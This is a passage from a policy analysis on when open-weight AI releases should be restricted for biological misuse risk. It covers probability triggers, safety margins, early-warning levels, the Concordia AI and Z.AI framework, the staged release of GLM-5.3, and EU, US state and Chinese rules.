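Some measures have benefits that don't depend on the forecast, which reduces their net cost. DNA screening, for example, also protects against attackers who don't use AI. If that benefit is worth 0.4, the net cost falls from 1 to 0.6, and the probability that triggers action falls from 5% to 3%. But if a measure might become hard to remove even though it doesn't work, its cost should include the years people would be stuck with it.

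Estimates of harm can move the trigger much further than this. A hypothetical screening law costs $1 billion a year and would prevent half the deaths from open-weight models. If there were 100,000 deaths, as in the forum post, and each were valued at $1 million, the law would avoid $50 billion of harm and the trigger would be 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an increase in risk that implies at least 1,200 deaths a year. At that minimum, the law would avoid $600 million of harm, so it would not be worth its cost even if the capability were certain to arrive. If each of those 1,200 deaths were valued at $10 million instead, the trigger would be about 17%.

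People can also abuse the rule by assuming a catastrophe large enough to justify almost any measure at almost any probability. An avoided harm of 20,000, for example, would lower the trigger to 0.005%. Counting only the harm that the particular measure would avoid, and explaining how it would do so, gives partial protection, because a restriction may do almost nothing to prevent an enormous catastrophe.

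### Preparing, restricting and forbidding

A policy that requires action at a "reasonable probability" is incomplete unless it specifies the action, because preparing, restricting and forbidding have different triggers. The table uses invented units again:

| Measure | Cost | Harm avoided | Trigger | Decision at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing: the government requires DNA screening | 1 | 20 | 5% | Act |
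| Restricting: one developer withholds its weights for a year | 1 | 3 | 33% | Wait |
| Forbidding: a law bans open release above a set capability | 12 | 16 | 75% | Wait |

Withholding one model avoids so little harm here because another developer would probably publish an equally capable one. Withholding would avoid 20 units of harm if nobody else did, but the chance of that is only 15%, so the expected harm avoided is 20 × 0.15 = 3 units. This is the marginal-risk argument in another form. An agreement among developers that raised the 15% to 60% would lower the trigger to about 8%.

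A shorter delay could also be worthwhile. If the developer lost 0.25 by waiting three months, and that gave it time for a worst-case test that would reliably detect the danger, the delay could avoid the same harm of 3, and the trigger would again be about 8%. At 25%, the developer should delay and test, but not yet commit to a full year.

People who disagree about open weights might still agree about preparation. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) separates duties on AI developers from public investment that would make a biological or cyber attack harder to carry out. Sceptics can support some of that investment because it also protects against ordinary outbreaks. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* also favours much better DNA screening, and argues that it could remove most of the risk at the lower threshold. The companies behind the July letter could accept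 a DNA screening law without giving up anything they asked for.

The mandatory testing Amodei proposes is a fairly light restriction because it would exempt the less capable models that startups and universities usually build, so its trigger should be much lower than a ban's. Amodei's objection to barring American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models also fits the rule. Legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be terrorists, so the measure would prevent almost no biological harm, and no forecast of biological capability could justify it.

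The case for forbidding open release is stronger at the upper threshold. If a model could help experts design far more destructive weapons, a ban might avoid ten times as much harm as in the table. The trigger for a ban would then fall from 75% to 7.5%, so a 25% forecast would justify one. The forum author expects open release to become more clearly harmful once models can significantly speed up research into biological weapons, and thinks DNA screening would then no longer remove most of the risk. A government that rejects a ban for the lower threshold could therefore still start drafting one for the upper threshold.

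## Building anticipation into a standard

Once a government or a group of developers has decided how likely a capability must be before they act, they have to turn that decision into rules others can apply. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), traditional risk management doesn't face the challenge of preparing for capabilities that have not yet emerged. A standard can build in that preparation with safety margins, early-warning levels, conditional commitments and retesting dates.

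### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap between the score that triggers action and the score at which a model is thought to be dangerous. A developer treats a model that scores inside the gap as if it had crossed the threshold. The gap has to cover errors in the test, improvements the developer makes to the model before the next test, and changes other people make to it after release.

Suppose that a developer thinks its models become dangerous at 70 points on some test. It tests every six months and releases updates in between. The table gives invented estimates of how far a model's real ability could exceed its latest score:

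| Source | Expected gain in points | Uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the test | 0 | 2 |
| Updates before the next test | 6 | 1 |
| Retraining by others, for open weights only | 8 | 2 |

The expected gains add up to 14 points. The uncertainties combine to less than their sum if they are independent, because three separate errors rarely all go the wrong way at once. The usual method is to add their squares and take the square root:

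√(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3

To be about 95% sure that the real figure is below 70, the developer allows for 1.64 times this amount:

margin = 6 + 8 + 1.64 × 3 ≈ 19

The developer should therefore act at 51 points. For a closed model that nobody else can retrain, the margin would be 6 + 1.64 × √5, or about 10 points, and the developer could wait until 60.

Better measurement makes the margin smaller. Testing every three months would remove about three points, and a worst-case test would remove most of the eight points for retraining, because its score would already reflect retraining. Some uncertainty would remain, because people may later find better ways to alter the model. The errors may also be correlated, since a test that misses a whole type of ability will probably understate what both the original and retrained models can do. Adding the three uncertainties directly gives a margin of about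 22 points.

A margin keeps weights from people who would have used the model harmlessly. If models gain one point a month, a developer with a 19-point margin starts withholding weights about a year and a half before its models would score 70.

A margin gives little protection if the developer is wrong about the dangerous level, and in biology nobody has established that level for any test. Sudden progress can also exceed the margin. Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3* reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that its hacking ability grew faster than expected during later training. Company figures reproduced in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) show a rise from 24.4 to 54.4 on a test of exploiting security flaws. A six-point allowance for updates would have been far too small, even though GLM-5.2 had come out only about two months earlier.

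### Early-warning levels

An early-warning level is also below the threshold, but it triggers preparation instead of the full response. The developer might have to finish building its filters, book an outside evaluator or alert a government. These steps are less burdensome than withholding a model, so a lower probability of danger justifies them. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels work this way, and Shanghai AI Lab used "yellow lines" for the same purpose in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

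Anthropic's two biological thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, are far apart, and much can change between them. A proposal published online after the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 would keep both and add warning levels in between, because partial evidence favours concluding that a model has not crossed CB-2, even if everyone acts in good faith. Evaluators can reach that conclusion from a single stage at which the model fails or the evidence is unclear, whereas concluding that it has crossed CB-2 requires evidence about the whole path from design to deployment, which they can't ethically test. Anthropic restricted research biology in Mythos 5 even though its thresholds did not require it to.

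Each new level would cover a single bottleneck and use results that a company can collect, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often someone has to correct the model. The company would choose the figures before seeing the results. The proposal doesn't suggest any figures, but Anthropic's trials with experts offer an example. Before Claude Mythos Preview reduced the average number of critical failures in a plan to 4.3, Anthropic could have promised to restrict research biology once that average fell below five.

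More warning levels mean more false alarms. If a developer watches six unrelated bottlenecks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26%. Requiring two alarms before the developer acts would reduce this to about 3%, but the developer might then ignore an alarm at the one bottleneck that matters. Warning levels also fail if reaching one leads only to another meeting, so a standard should specify what the developer has to prepare at each level, and by when.

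### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment specifies a result, a safeguard and a deadline. A developer might promise that if its model scores above a stated level in a worst-case test, it will keep the weights private and send the results to a government institute within 30 days. Company safety policies are based on similar promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the concept to METR's own work in 2023.

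The triggering result can also come from another company. An open-weight developer could promise to stop publishing frontier weights once any closed developer treats a model as having crossed the upper threshold, and to resume only after doing a worst-case test. This needs no forecast, because the closed model provides the warning. Any preparation the promise sets off should have a deadline shorter than the lag between closed and open-weight models. If that lag is four to eight months, a six-month deadline could already be too late.

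The developer gives up flexibility and may have to keep a promise based on a test that later proves poor. The more common danger is that it drops the promise. Anthropic's changes to its scaling buffer and to CB-2 may have been improvements, but the policy was voluntary, so nobody outside the company could have blocked the changes. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes company frameworks as vulnerable to competitive pressure. When one developer drops a commitment, its competitors have more reason to drop theirs.

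A standard can limit the damage by making the cautious outcome the default. If the developer must complete an independent test before publishing the weights, missing the deadline keeps them private, whereas a rule that allows publication unless a test finds a problem would let the release go ahead. The standard can also require notice of any change and keep the old rule for models the developer has already tested.

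Some developers will commit only if their competitors do the same. Suppose ten developers sign, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its promise for a year. If one departure releases everybody, the agreement has only about a 60% chance of lasting the year. If it stays in force after one or two departures, the chance rises to about 99%. A developer that leaves could still publish a dangerous model, but the agreement would still bind the others.

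### Re-testing and review

A standard also has to specify when an old test result stops being valid. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a system after any material change to its training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools, agent abilities or form of release. This rule would have covered GLM-5.3, which a rule requiring new tests only for a new base model would have missed.

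Changes elsewhere, such as a much better biological design tool from another group, wouldn't trigger this rule, so developers also need fixed dates for re-testing. Automated tests every three months seem affordable for a large company. Human trials are harder to repeat, and if they are as slow as Hong's laboratory trial, once a year is probably the most anyone could manage.

After a model is published, others can still act on the results of later tests. Tse and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could verify customers and monitor use, and that developers could look for patterns of misuse on similar closed services and check altered copies on public sites. They acknowledge that altered versions are often uploaded without the original restrictions on use, and that these methods miss some activity.

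A developer under pressure can use a review of the threshold itself to loosen it. A standard could reduce this risk by letting reviewers tighten a threshold immediately but making them wait until the next round of tests to loosen it.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework for open-weight models combines several of these devices. It covers only models close to the frontier and supplements a general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. Both frameworks use red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early signs that a developer should strengthen its safeguards.

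Tse and colleagues judge whether a model has crossed a threshold by considering four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment** is the setting in which people use the model, including any oversight.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, from malicious users to human error.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without additional safeguards. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get from it by retraining it.
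- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because DNA companies screen their orders.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than the society can absorb, so a model that is unacceptable in one society could be acceptable in a better-prepared one.

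Tse and colleagues argue that the misuse threshold should be set at a lower level of measured capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open-weight model can't control where it is used or who uses it. Ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups all get access at once. The framework also allows the threshold to rise over time if outside researchers find threats and help to fix them.

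The case for a lower trigger is convincing, but a standard needs to specify which score the trigger applies to. In the invented example, the developer acts at 51 points instead of 60 because it tested the published model. If it had tested a retrained version, lowering the trigger by the full nine points would count the effect of retraining twice. A smaller reduction would still make sense because the developer can't correct mistakes after release.

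The resilience dimension is harder to apply to open-weight models. People anywhere can download the model, and a pandemic that starts in one country can spread to others. A developer should therefore probably judge resilience by the least prepared places the model could reach, not by its home country.

The framework then sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
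|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for altered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation, then monitors reports of their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards | Releases the model in stages or only to approved users, or hosts it while considering whether to publish the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release until it has reassessed the model |

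The yellow zone works differently for open weights. In the general framework, its safeguards include identity checks, filters on requests and answers, and control over where people use the model. A developer loses all three when it publishes the weights, so a model in the yellow zone is not yet ready for full publication. It can move to green if further tests show less danger, if its built-in safeguards prove durable, or if society becomes better prepared.

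Tse and colleagues give no test score, probability or number of deaths that separates one zone from another, and they recommend an overall judgement instead of a test for each dimension. Two developers could therefore follow the framework carefully and put the same model in different zones. Z.AI, which employs three of the eight contributors, publishes models that the framework would govern, so it benefits from wording that leaves the decision with the developer, but a lower trigger for open weights would restrict its own releases. An independent body could keep the framework's structure and add numerical thresholds.

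### Tiers of openness

*Beyond the Binary*, completed in July 2025 by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, also proposes basing a model's openness on its risk. It puts more of the burden of proof on the developer than the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework does. The developer should publish the weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be managed, whereas the framework lets it publish if it judges the remaining risk broadly acceptable. If the tests are too weak to show much either way, *Beyond the Binary* would favour holding the weights back, while the framework leaves more room to publish.

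The two proposals also give outsiders different roles. *Beyond the Binary* would have government institutes and specialists assess models and define safety thresholds, while governments regulate use and improve preparedness. It points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Letting each developer define its own tiers would not solve this problem.

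Tiers can spare smaller models from unnecessary checks. In mid-2025, some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times as large as others. But a tier based on size alone could miss a small model trained specifically for biology, so a quick capability test would be a better first filter.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows how tiers can work in practice. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, and Z.AI then offered broader access through its own service. Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and other preparations, on 28 August according to KIberblick.

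eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.AI kept the most sensitive hacking features for vetted partners and added safeguards against malicious requests. The company also published a list of 2,436 security flaws in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds before. Wagner's employer co-wrote the framework that now presents the release as an example, as did Z.AI itself, so an outside assessment would carry more weight.

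Staged release gives evaluators time to find problems while the developer can still halt the release. In cybersecurity, it also lets defenders fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that monitoring becomes harder as access expands, and after publication the developer can no longer enforce the earlier stages' limits on access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register for continued access to their most capable hacking models.

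The licence has a little influence over how the model is used after publication. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that some large companies hosting the model for others must pass a security review by Z.AI. That may keep the model off careless commercial services, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to respect a licence. Z.AI also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. A standard would have to specify whether smaller versions go through the same stages.

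Two weeks would achieve much less in biology, where defences take longer to build. A biological standard should tie each stage to a result instead of a fixed number of days, because staging only delays a release that no result can stop. The account by Tse and colleagues gives the order of Z.AI's stages, but no result that would have kept the weights private.

### Defences outside the developer's control

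In August 2026, RAND (2026) published a strategy with nine measures against biological attacks that involve AI. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of products and customers. Three more aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response. The last two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs. Lead author Steph Guerra explained in a podcast from RAND (2026) that the strategy focuses on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic.

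Different measures work against different attackers. Guerra said in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that model safeguards might stop someone acting alone but wouldn't slow a sophisticated state programme, though early detection and attribution might deter one. Broadly, controls on information and materials suit the lower threshold, while the upper threshold also needs detection and deterrence. However, deterrence does little against people who don't mind being caught.

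The three access measures and the monitoring of AI use depend largely on whoever provides the model or tool, so they do little about open weights already in circulation. The other five still work, at least in part, whichever model an attacker uses.

Screening DNA orders is the most developed of these. Companies that make DNA compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. Partial coverage helps less than the share of participating companies suggests, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. The Belfer Center notes that American rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every supplier. Screening also costs companies money and delays some legitimate orders.

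Screening is weaker at the upper threshold. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that fixed lists could miss new sequences designed by AI, though it adds that designing novel organisms with ease is still well beyond the best AI systems. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) proposes adaptive screening, which would also cover remotely operated laboratories and machines that make DNA on site. It also calls for tools to distinguish natural sequences from AI-generated ones and help trace an attack to its source.

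A record of how someone designed a sequence could also help. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose digitally signed records that would reveal any later changes, so that a DNA company could check where an order came from. They consider the technology mature. The harder problems are who would run the system, how to avoid burdening smaller research groups, and who would have time to read the records. A valid record would show how someone designed a sequence, but not what they intend to do with it.

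Detection could catch attackers who get past these checks. An AI company, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller may each see activity that looks harmless on its own. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary of RAND's strategy, argues that combining these observations could reveal a pattern but would require a central system that no single organisation can provide. Such a system could expose private research or put innocent scientists under suspicion, so it would need limits on who can see the data and how long they can keep it.

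If an attack succeeds, defenders can still find the outbreak early, treat people and stop the spread, which also helps against natural outbreaks. Limits on biological data have a greater drawback because they can slow research. Guerra told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that legitimate scientists could still get the riskiest datasets through tiered access. She also said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, which leaves time to build some of the slower defences.

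### What could be ready in time

RAND warns that some of its measures will take years to build and that several lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Planning is also at an early stage. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes a meeting in May 2026 at which 15 specialists were still working out the resources, responsibilities and measures of success for related proposals.

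The times in this table are rough estimates based on who would have to act, compared with the working lag of four to eight months at the lower threshold:

| Measure | Who has to act | Likely time | Ready within the lag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case test of a new open-weight model | Its developer | About three months | Yes |
| Sharing warning signs | AI developers, DNA companies and governments | Months for a trial, longer for a full system | Only as a trial |
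| Signed design records | Toolmakers and DNA companies | Months for a trial, longer for wide use | Only as a trial |
| Compulsory DNA screening | Legislatures, then DNA companies | About 18 months | No |
| Better outbreak detection and attribution | Governments and laboratories | Years | Only where existing systems can expand |
| Faster vaccine production | Governments and manufacturers | Years | No |

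Much of this time may already have passed for the lower threshold, because current open-weight models may have the capability. Developers and DNA companies should start the quick measures now. Governments should also start the slow ones, since protection that arrives late is still useful.

At the upper threshold, there may still be time to use early-warning levels. If a closed model's crossing is the first signal, preparation has to fit within the lag. Otherwise the warning has to come earlier:

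warning needed before the closed model crosses = preparation time − lag

With a one-year lag, a screening law that takes 18 months requires a warning six months before a closed model crosses the threshold. Vaccine capacity that takes three years to build requires a warning two years before. If leading closed models gain one point a month on a relevant test, work on the law should start when they score six points below the threshold, and work on vaccine capacity when they score 24 points below. An uncertain result could also serve as a warning. Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out CB-2 for Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a good reason to begin work on both.

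## What laws and official codes require

Governments have now put into law some commitments that companies could previously drop at will. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on its market, and an official Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil them. Three American states have also passed laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some duties, including yearly audits, do not apply until 2028.

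| Instrument | Who sets the threshold? | Does it look ahead? | Does it cover open weights? | What follows from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, within limits | Yes, for the developer's own models | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Fines under the Act; the Code is voluntary |
| California SB 53 | The developer | Hardly | Yes, above a computing threshold | Up to $1 million per violation |
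| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Hardly | Yes, above a computing threshold | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Hardly | Yes, above a computing threshold | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### Who sets the threshold

None of these laws and codes sets a limit on a model's biological capabilities. Each leaves that to the developer, and a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 confirms that the law prescribes no particular standards.

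The European Code limits the developer's choice the most. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. The Code covers both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the harm they could do, which roughly match the lower and upper thresholds.

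A threshold such as Anthropic's CB-1, which the company finds hard to apply, might not count as measurable. The Code doesn't specify where to set each tier, but developers have to justify their tiers and send an unredacted copy of their framework to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. Officials there can therefore question a threshold that looks too high.

The American laws require less. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses almost the same words. A developer could satisfy either law by defining its threshold as "significant help to novices."

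### What counts as a catastrophe

The states define the harm that a threshold should prevent. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois copied the definition. For a biological incident to qualify, the model must have provided "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon.

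The statute sets a number for severity, which most company thresholds lack, but none for likelihood. In the worked example, the hypothetical Model A added 0.0009, or about one in 1,100, to the annual chance of an attack that kills 20,000 people. That death toll is 400 times the statutory minimum of 50, but a developer could still argue about whether the added chance is "material".

The definition also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. The New York and Illinois texts add that the information must be available from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general model trained on broad data. A developer can therefore point to a textbook but can't use the exclusion merely because somebody else's open-weight model gives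 the same answer, which removes much of the problem of a baseline that shifts as new models are released.

Some of the problem remains. If people post a model's answers on a website, it is unclear whether the source is the website or the model. The exclusion also covers only information, but a model may be most useful for working out why an experiment failed, which a textbook containing the same facts doesn't do.

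### Computing power as an early trigger

Legislators have used the amount of computation in training to decide which models a law covers. Developers can estimate this before training begins, whereas a law that applied only to dangerous models would need a test for danger. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while US state laws use a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) says the EU threshold may change. For now, the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have duties under the EU's rules but not under New York's.

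President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Specialised models need far less computing to become useful in their field, so the general threshold would have missed them. However, a model with only 40% sequence data would presumably have been subject to the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

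The state laws set no such threshold. They cover only foundation models that produce general output and can handle a wide range of tasks, so they exclude most biological design tools, regardless of how much computing power the developers use.

Compute also predicts capability less well as training becomes more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is well above the states' threshold. Eight months later, another developer could reach the same ability with about 0.96 × 10²⁶ operations and publish the weights without falling under the state laws. Distillation could cut the figure further, because it lets a developer imitate a stronger model without repeating its training.

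The computing threshold therefore tends to cover the first model with a dangerous ability and miss the open-weight models that follow. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but a late amendment excluded foundation models below the threshold, according to a California Legislature analysis. The state will review its definitions every year from 2027, according to another California Legislature analysis. A yearly review is slow compared with a lag of four to eight months, particularly if a change then requires a new law.

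Lowering the compute threshold would catch more followers, but also many harmless models. Compute seems most useful for deciding who has to run a quick biology test, as Koessler and colleagues suggested. The test result would then determine who has to do more.

### How far the rules look ahead

The Code goes furthest here, requiring signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories may draw on surveys or on forecasts they make together. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and use their best efforts to keep gathering relevant information after a model is on the market.

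Several other duties concern the near future:

- A safety margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that understate its ability, and safeguards that people get round. The Code leaves its size to the developer.
- A yearly review of the framework must consider how the developer expects to build and release models over the next 12 months.
- The report on each model must describe how the company plans to develop it over the next six months.
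- If a developer can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before it proceeds.

The last of these could be demanding for developers of open-weight models, because they have to consider what others could turn a model into years later.

The forecasts cover only the developer's own models. A developer of closed models doesn't have to estimate when an open-weight model will match its latest one, although that date would determine how long its safeguards remain useful. The AI Office is better placed to make this estimate because it receives every signatory's forecasts.

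Suppose three closed developers each report a 20% chance of crossing the upper threshold within a year. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one crosses it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The true figure is probably lower, because an obstacle that delays one developer may delay them all. Adding a lag of a year would then give a rough forecast for open-weight models. The Code doesn't tell the AI Office to make this calculation. The result would mean little if the companies had defined their tiers differently, so the Office would first have to ask them all the same question.

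The state laws require much less. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and the word "foreseeable" in the definition of catastrophic risk implies that it should give some thought to the future. But no developer has to publish a date, a probability or an early-warning level.

### How the rules treat open weights

The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made the same distinction, and its safety section applied to all providers of models with systemic risk, whatever the licence.

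The final Code has no separate chapter on open weights, but several of its rules come close to requiring a worst-case test. Evaluators must be as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and the Code names fine-tuning (further training) as one method. Safeguards must also be robust against fine-tuning, "taking into account the model’s release and distribution strategy". A developer that tested only the published version of its model, with refusals intact, would have trouble showing it had followed these rules. The Code also suggests that developers expand access in stages and hold back the weights at first.

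Some of its remedies, such as withdrawing or recalling a model whose risk has become unacceptable, work only for closed models.

The Code also reduces a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and exempts the developer from an outside evaluation. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, within a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. An open-weight model that matches a closed one would probably fail the second condition, since users can run it without the closed model's filters. Small increases in risk could still accumulate if each model approved this way became the reference for the next. The Code calls for a wide safety margin in these comparisons, but keeping the same reference model for several years would protect better against this.

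A signatory no longer has to meet the Code's requirements for protecting a model from theft once anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense because a thief would gain little. However, a model that is weaker overall could still be better at biology, so a developer should compare the two models' biological abilities before relying on the exemption.

In New York and Illinois, deploying a model means making it available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. That plainly includes publishing its weights, but neither law sets a stricter threshold for models released this way. The developer's size matters more, because only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue need a framework. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, and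 report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to set a biological threshold.

### What follows from a breach

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the European Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the Act in another way, and signing doesn't guarantee compliance. The Act allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

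The American penalties are much smaller. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. California's cap is $1 million per violation. A company with $2 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $60 million in Europe, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in New York.

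In all three states, large developers can face penalties for breaking their own frameworks. This makes previously voluntary promises enforceable, but it also rewards vague ones. The attorney general could easily prove a violation if a company promised to withhold a model's weights at a score of 50 points on a named test, then published them when the model scored 52. A company that promised to act on "significant" uplift could dispute what "significant" means. Requiring measurable thresholds, as the European Code does, would reduce the advantage of being vague.

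A developer can also change its framework, though New York and Illinois require it to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. It could loosen a threshold on 1 March, publish the weights on 5 March and explain the change on 30 March. It must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the release date, so outsiders might notice the change earlier, but they still couldn't undo the release. A developer releasing open weights should therefore publish the justification first.

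Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Beginning in 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit covers compliance with the law, including whether the developer followed its framework, but the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the threshold is low enough. Because audits are annual, a developer may publish a model's weights months before the next audit. An earlier version of California's bill required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

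No federal statute sets a biological threshold. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for companies that break it. Federal rules could replace some state duties. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard if it was substantially equivalent and included independent audits, while New York would accept a federal standard only for incident reporting.

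### China and the United Nations

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, is guidance, not law. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of biological weapons and that flaws in an open foundation model can pass to everything people build on it. It doesn't give a test score or level of ability at which a developer must keep weights private. Developers such as Z.AI therefore rely largely on their own thresholds, including those they promised at the Seoul summit to set.

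The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has called for shared thresholds. Two developers can obey all the laws described here and still reach opposite decisions about equally capable models. Common wording would fix this only if developers also used the same baseline, tests, and rule for unclear results.

### A developer near the lower threshold

Suppose a company plans to publish a model's weights in February 2027. It trained the model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and earned $600 million last year. Its worst-case tests can't rule out that the model has crossed the lower threshold.

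| Place | What the developer has to do | What could stop publication? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce the risk. Under the Code, this includes testing versions with safeguards removed, usually with outside evaluators, and sending a report to the AI Office | A finding that the risk is not acceptable, after allowing for a safety margin |
| California | Publish a framework and follow it; summarise the risk assessment by the release date | The developer's own framework |
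| New York | The same as in California, and file a disclosure statement with the state | The developer's own framework, or a missing disclosure statement |
| Illinois | File a disclosure statement and publish a report on the model; the framework and audit duties start in 2028 | A missing disclosure statement; from 2028, also the developer's own framework |
| China | Consider the national guidance | No fixed biological threshold |

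Under the Code, the developer would have to confirm its framework at least two weeks before release. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days a suitable minimum for most evaluations, so the developer should begin testing by early January. If the results remain unclear, the safety margin should count against publication. The developer could host the model itself while testing further.

Under the three American state laws, the outcome depends on the framework the developer has already written. A framework with a precautionary trigger would require the developer to add safeguards or withhold the weights, while one that required proof of danger would allow publication. If the developer had used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, none of the state laws would apply, though the European duties still would. If its revenue had been $200 million, it wouldn't need a framework in any of the three states.

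The developer might try to avoid the European duties by blocking downloads in the EU. People elsewhere could still share the weights, so Europeans would face much the same risk without the assessment EU law requires.
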